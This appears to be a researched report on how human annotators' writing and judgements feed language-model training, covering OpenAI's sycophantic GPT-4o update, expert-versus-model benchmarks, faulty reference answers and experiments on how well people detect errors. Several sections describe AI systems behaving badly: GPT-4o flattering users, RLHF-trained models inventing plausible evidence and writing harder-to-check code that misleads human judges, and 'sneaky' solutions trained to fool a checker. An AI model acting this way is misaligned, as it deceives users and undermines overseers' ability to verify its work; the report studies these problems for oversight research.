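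| Project | What annotators wrote | What annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | No demonstrations; Reddit users had written the summaries to imitate | 64,832 comparisons |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and some of the prompts | Rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Their side of the conversation, with optional edits | About 160,000 comparisons |
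| Llama 2, 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations, and prompts for the comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Prompts, edits and a small amount of other data | Comparisons in six rounds, with near ties discarded |

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Developers' more recent documents contain few such numbers. Chalkidis found that most of the information about annotators came from the early papers, while later reports concentrated on test scores and new abilities. OpenAI wrote that it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many. Chalkidis found no further details about OpenAI's annotators in the documents for later models, up to GPT-5 in 2025.

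The documents show that people were still comparing answers in 2025. Anthropic says the human work behind Claude 3 included choosing preferred answers, evaluating answers against a range of criteria and trying to provoke unsafe behaviour, and it describes the work for Claude 4 in similar terms. New public collections of human comparisons also kept appearing, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers various tasks and languages.

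People were still writing, too. Meta's short description of Llama 4 mentions a mixture of human data from vendors and model-written data for safety training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's models are first trained on ideal answers from both people and existing models, but gives no proportions.

In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reports that it included answers by human experts in the last part of reinforcement learning, as examples of good style and quality. The company had noticed that models become wordy and formulaic when they learn only from model-written answers. This is a reason to keep some human writers even after models know more than they do, although Zhipu AI presents the observation as its motive, not as a measured result.

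Outside vendors also helped Zhipu AI develop questions in mathematics and science, including some that require tools such as a search engine or a calculator. AI judges or other automatic systems marked the model's answers right or wrong. The company kept mathematics and science questions that its previous model rarely or never solved, provided that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve them. This makes broken or impossible questions less likely, but it also excludes questions that no available model can solve, where a human expert could add most. For role-playing conversations, where no single answer is right, Zhipu AI used both people and automatic methods to filter the data.

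*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a research project that used human writing in a related way. The researchers took published work by experts, including academic papers and prize-winning fiction, as a standard for a model's writing. A second model learned to write rubrics that separated the experts' texts from the first model's, and the first model then trained to score well on those rubrics. Its writing improved greatly in all three areas tested. No annotator had to judge individual answers, but the method needs examples better than what the model already writes. The researchers also warn that the rubrics may favour their own model and do not fully capture what makes expert writing good.

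Human text also matters in the first stage of training. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it removed bulk auto-generated text from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate by learning from other models' output. For later training on tasks that can't be checked mechanically, DeepSeek used rubrics and a reward model that writes out its evaluations, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

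Some developers can do without human comparisons in reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Mellum 2 only on prompts whose answers a program could check. This training needed no reward model and so avoided the errors one would have introduced. The method can't be used on prompts whose answers a program can't check.

These reports are better evidence of what developers chose to do than of what works best. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so annotators may have been involved even when a report doesn't mention them. Chalkidis worries that this omission hides the labour behind the models. The survey of rubrics notes that Chinese developers often document their practices only in part.

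Developers also rarely change one kind of label without changing anything else. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta added editing, discarded near ties, changed its training method and used much more model-written data, so we can't tell from Llama 3's better performance how much the edits helped. Developers may also stop buying demonstrations simply because comparisons are cheaper. Touvron and colleagues praised reinforcement learning partly because it saved time and money.

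### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update to ChatGPT is unusually open about how a company weighed conflicting human judgements. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

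OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.92 to 0.63. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering answer comes out ahead once clicks have more than about 36% of the weight, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

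Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent considerable time talking to it, were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was giving the automatic tests and the user trial more weight than the experts' judgement.

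The users knew what they liked, but a click records a reaction to one answer soon after reading it. OpenAI also needed to know how months of such answers would affect people. A larger trial would only have measured the same short-term reaction more precisely. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

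The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem. They had long conversations with each new model and knew OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They could therefore recognise a change across many answers that might each have seemed pleasant on their own.

One episode can't show that experts should always overrule users. The testers detected this fault, but their false-alarm rate is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Their warning was also too vague to show what needed fixing.

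OpenAI responded by promising to give such impressions more weight and, if necessary, to block releases because of them even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. A vague warning is most useful when it leads to a specific test like this. For example, testers could show the model the same bad business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it, and see whether the model's opinion changes.

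## Comparisons of experts' answers with models' answers

Meta stopped buying demonstrations for Llama 2 once its model's answers were competitive with those of annotators picked for good writing. Physicians, lawyers and physicists might still write demonstrations worth imitating, but these have to be better than what the model would have written. Developers also use experts' answers as references and mark a model wrong when it disagrees with them, so those answers have to be correct.

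### Physicians

OpenAI has made several of these comparisons in medicine. For HealthBench, its first test of medical conversation, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 realistic scenarios and about 48,000 criteria for marking the answers. *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, a news article from The Decoder, reports that in September 2024 physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but the answers they wrote without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

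HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers consultations, clinical documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics. OpenAI then asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

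| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the clinical tools and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

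In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. All the scores are therefore a poor guide to everyday practice, and the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they get 44% of ordinary cases right. But this selection probably didn't help the models beat the physicians, because cases chosen for being hard for models should lower the models' scores more than the physicians'.

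A more serious concern is that GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, so it graded its own answers along with everyone else's. In the first HealthBench, OpenAI found that its AI judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but the judge and the physicians could both overrate long, orderly answers. OpenAI reduced one likely advantage of the models by taking points off answers of more than 2,000 characters.

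OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later comparison, also judged by people. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the first group's on every criterion. The panel found that the model missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context and ignored how health care works locally less often than the first group did.

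OpenAI built both tests and had an interest in the result. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers for the company, which uses their feedback to shape ChatGPT's responses, so its models may be unusually well adapted to such rubrics. But Claude Opus 4.7, from a competitor, also scored higher than the physicians. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) provides some evidence from outside OpenAI, on diabetes counselling based on data from glucose monitors. Raters who were not told who had written each answer gave the model's a median quality score of 4.5 and the clinicians' 3.8. However, the two sets of answers differed markedly in length, which may have influenced the raters or revealed the source.

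When OpenAI released the first HealthBench, it acknowledged another limitation, that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers. This is a good reason not to conclude that the models practise medicine better than physicians. It matters less for annotation, because annotators who write demonstrations are paid to write such answers.

#### A standard the physicians' own answers did not meet

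The physicians' low score is more surprising because physicians wrote the rubrics. But they settled the rubrics over several stages of review, so a rubric can include a point that only one of them thought of. Someone writing an answer has to think of every point alone and fit them all into readable prose.

OpenAI found a similar pattern with citations. In 355 examples, three physicians independently named the sources an answer should cite. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the physicians who wrote answers did.

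A model trained to imitate the physicians' answers would learn from answers that scored lower than its own. Developers can still use the rubrics to find where it could improve, since even the best system scored 41 points below the maximum. A later section explains how developers turn rubric scores into rewards.

Physicians find much less to correct in everyday use. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their clinical work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. But if they noticed only half of the bad answers, the true share of bad answers would be about 0.8% instead of 0.4%.

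### Professional work in 44 occupations

Professionals still had a small lead over the best model in a broader comparison. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. These experts turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task took about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the professional's work and the models' work without being told which was which.

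Experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, to be as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure was 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Much stronger models have come out since these comparisons, so professionals may no longer be ahead.

The experts sometimes rejected a model's work for reasons other than incorrect content. Claude's most common reason for losing was that it had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5's was formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults before submitting them, and made other technical improvements, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. The tasks came with unusually complete instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the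 missing context.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

#### How much the experts agreed

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's answer, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would agree about 56% of the time on this measure, so the experts agreed well above chance but still often disagreed.

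Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Llama 2's annotators had also found it harder to choose as the answers improved. An AI judge based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but less often on work by the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because models often favour their own answers.

#### Time spent writing and judging

On the 220 tasks, professionals also took much less time to review a model's attempt (109 minutes on average) than to do the work themselves (404 minutes). An expert could therefore review nearly four model answers in the time it takes to write one demonstration.

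The same figures show when trying a model first saves time. Suppose an expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task if the attempt isn't good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, the expected time is 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes, where w is the model's win rate. This is less than 404 minutes only if w is above 27%. GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down, while GPT-5 would have cut the average from 404 minutes to about 360. The calculation assumes that the expert always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

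### Errors in experts' reference answers

An expert can prefer one piece of work to another without thinking either is perfect, but marking a model against a reference answer assumes the reference is right. Several recent audits found that reference answers to difficult questions are often wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects. After an audit in 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the answers in chemistry and biology were probably wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba then reviewed the whole set for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside specialists checked each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. The team accepted only 668 questions unchanged. They corrected another 1,143 after two expert teams independently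 proposed repairs, and could not settle the remaining 689.

Some corrections changed only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. Where the experts changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Across the whole exam, models typically gained 7 to 10 percentage points. Alibaba develops models, and the models' attempts were part of the evidence, so the audit was not fully independent of the kind of system it was meant to measure. After the audit, more than a quarter of the questions still had no answer that the experts would vouch for.

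Some of the mistakes are ordinary. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a question about the apparent angles between stars that asks for the ratio of two values of 1 − cos θ. The reference answer was −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The question's author had the right algebra but made an arithmetic mistake at the end. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

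The team, based mainly at Yale, gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 physics questions from the exam. Under the original marking, the model failed every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed those 98 cases and attributed 86 to faults in the question or its reference answer, four to errors by the grader, and eight to mistakes by the model.

In programming, the original programmer's fix may be good, but the usual fault is that the tests reject other fixes that are just as good. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by having three engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and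 they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

The tests for 35.5% of the 138 problems required details that a correct program didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the description had left out. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The company then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

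Leading specialists make such mistakes as well. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right. The researchers first marked several of those 49 wrong, but then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

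### Why better models expose more bad references

As a model improves, a reviewer who checks its disagreements with the reference answers is more likely to find that the reference is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the model never gives the same wrong answer. All 50 then appear to be model errors, along with the model's real mistakes on the other 950 questions, which become rarer as it improves.

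| Model's true accuracy | Real mistakes | Wrong references | Share of apparent errors due to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Although the experts are equally reliable in every row, their reference answers are usually right when they disagree with the weak model and usually wrong when they disagree with the strong one.

The audits' most striking percentages don't describe the tests as a whole. The 86 faulty physics questions made up 88% of the disputed cases but 43% of all 202 questions. OpenAI's engineers found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. The 43% and 16% are minimums because the audits didn't check the questions that the models had passed.

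Ansari and colleagues avoided this limitation on two other physics tests by reviewing questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and in 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

### Re-checking disputed answers

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, the reviewer has to establish whether the question has a definite answer, whether the reference gives it, and whether the model's answer is the same one in a different form. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which made them less likely to follow its mistakes. For Humanity's Last Exam and three other tests, the reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI,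 which may have swayed them.

On those four tests, two reviewers examined 196 of the disputed cases and put 140 of them (71%) in the same category. A third reviewer settled the rest. The re-checked labels are more reliable than the original references, but they still depend on human judgement.

The reviewers also confirmed some mistakes. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly derived the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. A careful reader could notice that the model had answered a different question, even without the physics expertise needed to derive the three numbers.

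#### The bias of checking only one side

Re-checking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the reference answers mark 70 of its answers right. Experts re-check the other 30 and find that 15 are correct, so the score rises to 85. But five of the 70 accepted answers may be wrong, because the model made the same mistake as the reference or reached the accepted answer by luck. The true score would then be 80, but the experts would miss those five mistakes because they didn't re-check the accepted answers.

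*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a general formula for this problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a model's measured accuracy depends on its true accuracy θ and the checker's two error rates. With the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, it is

(1 − f)θ + (1 − d)(1 − θ).

In the example, θ is 80%, f is 15/80 and d is 15/20, which gives the original score of 70%. Perfect re-checking of the rejected answers reduces f to zero but doesn't change the second term. The new score is θ + (1 − d)(1 − θ), which is too high unless d is 100%. Here the re-check still brings the score closer to the truth, from ten points too low to five points too high. If the original errors had cancelled out, the original score would have been accurate and the re-check would have made it too high.

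GDPval shows how large the effect could be where experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The researchers were studying how serious the failures were and did not change the scores. If they had, GPT-5's win rate, ignoring ties, would have risen from 39% to about 53%. If new experts had also reviewed its wins and overturned 23% of them, the win rate would have been only about 44%.

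The physics scores on Humanity's Last Exam are open to the same objection. When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions and retested GPT-5.6-Sol on the remaining 116, its score rose from 47% to 79%. But 104 of those 116 remained because the model had already given an accepted answer in the earlier run, and the reviewers had not checked any of them for faults. The result on CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because the reviewers checked every question and kept 49 of the 50, mostly after repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%.

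The risk of undeserved passes depends on the test. Most of the answers in TheoPhysEval are numbers that are hard to guess, so an expert and a model who make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same wrong answer. They could still make the same mistake if the expert relied on AI, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some experts used AI tools when solving their problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model could also pass by remembering the published software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered details of the software that the problem description did not give.

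The remedy is to have experts re-check some accepted answers as well, ideally without telling them which answers the original marking had accepted. This need not take much of their time. If experts had examined a random 30 of the 104 accepted physics answers and found nothing wrong, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the 104 had been wrongly accepted.

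## Experiments on unaided judgement

Re-checking answers helps only if the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Several experiments have tested this by asking people to judge answers without AI help and comparing their verdicts with gold labels. The results give people's actual detection and false-alarm rates, which show when following their verdicts is better than accepting every answer. Most of the models tested date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

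### Errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a model's tone affects which errors annotators notice. Five models, including Llama 2 13B, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers, and cautious and uncertain in others.

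Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. All were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs, and the researchers asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to create gold labels.

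| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers | According to the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their percentages are imprecise. They also knew what they were testing. But the 22-point gap for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance.

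Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and people rated it lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. They also rated these swapped answers as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. People's general impression of an answer seems to influence how they judge its particular faults.

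A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may just sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human comparisons, gave answers that sounded more assertive than other models' answers with the same rated quality. This may mean such training rewards a confident tone, but the evidence is weak because the models differed in many other ways.

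### Models trained on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made it more convincing without making it more accurate. They measured how accurately people judged the model's answers before and after this training. They used versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with about 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024.

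One task was reading comprehension. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

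In the other task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task. They paid judges more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. They had also dropped candidates who blindly agreed with the model or were very careless in a trial round, so these judges were probably better than typical crowdworkers.

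For reading comprehension, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This was a realistic substitute, since students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing the full set.

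| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before training | After | Wrong answers approved, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first setting, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

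The readers also lost most of their advantage over accepting every answer. In the Chatbot Arena setting, the model was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after. Readers' verdicts were right 59% of the time before and 52% after, so their lead shrank from about seven points to two. After training, they rejected about 30% of wrong answers and, by a rough calculation from these figures, about 26% of right ones. By the theory described earlier, verdicts that reject wrong and right answers at such similar rates would give a model almost no push towards the truth.

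#### How the model became more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had misled them. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more plausible. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted judges to the error. Its arguments were more consistent after training.

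The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students therefore relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed these. One program passed all four of a student's tests, and the student was completely confident that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test.

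The researchers also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. The share of correct answers rose, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

#### The time limit

The judges had about three minutes to read 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes. The time limit probably explains why they made so many mistakes even before training. It can't by itself explain why they made more afterwards, because it was the same in both conditions.

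The judges also tried at least as hard after the model was trained. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, but this is weaker evidence because we can't tell whether the trained model's arguments would have taken longer to check.

The time limit may still have made the effect larger. A reader with half an hour could check the passage for a quotation and find that it was invented. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we don't know how much of the increase would remain with more time. The results apply best to annotators who work quickly, as Hosking's crowdworkers did, and are weak evidence about experts who have a whole afternoon.

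#### A dispute about the training

A more serious objection concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the typical length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

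They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. In the Chatbot Arena setting, the only one they reran, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in the original set-up, though, it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model also seems to have mattered.

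Wen and colleagues replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies have to shorten texts in training, and that their own team had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long source either. The critics answered that the original paper had mentioned neither choice and had presented its training as standard practice.

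The human results still stand, since real people did approve these wrong answers. But given the critique, the reading experiment is evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't see the source, which is close to the problem of partial views that Lang and colleagues analysed. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether people would have approved more errors from the model trained on full passages.

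The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short during training, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to be persuasive, but it doesn't encourage clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems. When models were rewarded only for the right final answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

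The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They showed each person a balance of right and wrong solutions, dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 verdicts. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. But they had told the judges to assess the whole solution, so someone who rejected bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number would have counted as wrong.

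People judged the solutions less accurately and more slowly after this training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions that had been optimised less. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking would be most useful. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the time limit was the same throughout, so the change in the solutions explains the decline. But people given pencil, paper and ten minutes might have done much better.

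#### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. They used a small AI judge, trained with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, and repeated the following steps for several rounds:

1. The small judge learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model solves new problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns most for correct solutions that the judge finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns most for incorrect solutions that the judge finds convincing.
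3. The solutions from both roles join the examples used to train the next round's judge, so tricks that worked once are less likely to work again.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, a sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five to make Shawna 15, then multiplied 15 by five to get 75. Every calculation in the later version is right, so a reader has to compare it with the wording of the problem to find the mistake.

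People took no part in this training, yet they found the helpful solutions easier to judge after each round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. However, the method raised the model's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check.

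The researchers also reported that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or learned from practice. The method can make answers easier for annotators to check, but someone still has to supply gold labels for training, because the large model's reward depends on whether each solution is correct.

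### Experts checking an AI judge

Annotators increasingly check scores that an AI judge has already given. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) tested how well experts do this when the judge is a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. The experts had no second AI to help them find the judge's mistakes.

In a study by Dong and colleagues, 12 people with teaching experience from Taiwanese universities watched 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had deliberately changed some of its scores by two points or more. The researchers kept 26 of these errors, all of which an expert could detect from the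 video. A researcher set the gold labels after reviewing the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments.

If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

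With d = 0.44 and f = 0.10, the threshold derived earlier, f/(d + f), is 0.10/0.54, or about 18.5%. The planted errors put the AI's error rate above that level, but of the 86 scores the researchers hadn't changed, only six (7%) were more than a point away from the gold label.

| Scores the experts checked | Share that were wrong | Accuracy when accepting every score | Accuracy when following the experts |
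|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct scores and 26 planted errors | 25% | 75% | 79% |
| The 86 unchanged scores | 7% | 93% | 87% |

The second row assumes that the experts would catch real errors as often as planted ones. If so, overruling the AI whenever an expert disagreed would make the scores less accurate. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong score did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The experts' disagreement would still help identify scores for a second review, since about a quarter of the scores they rejected would be wrong.

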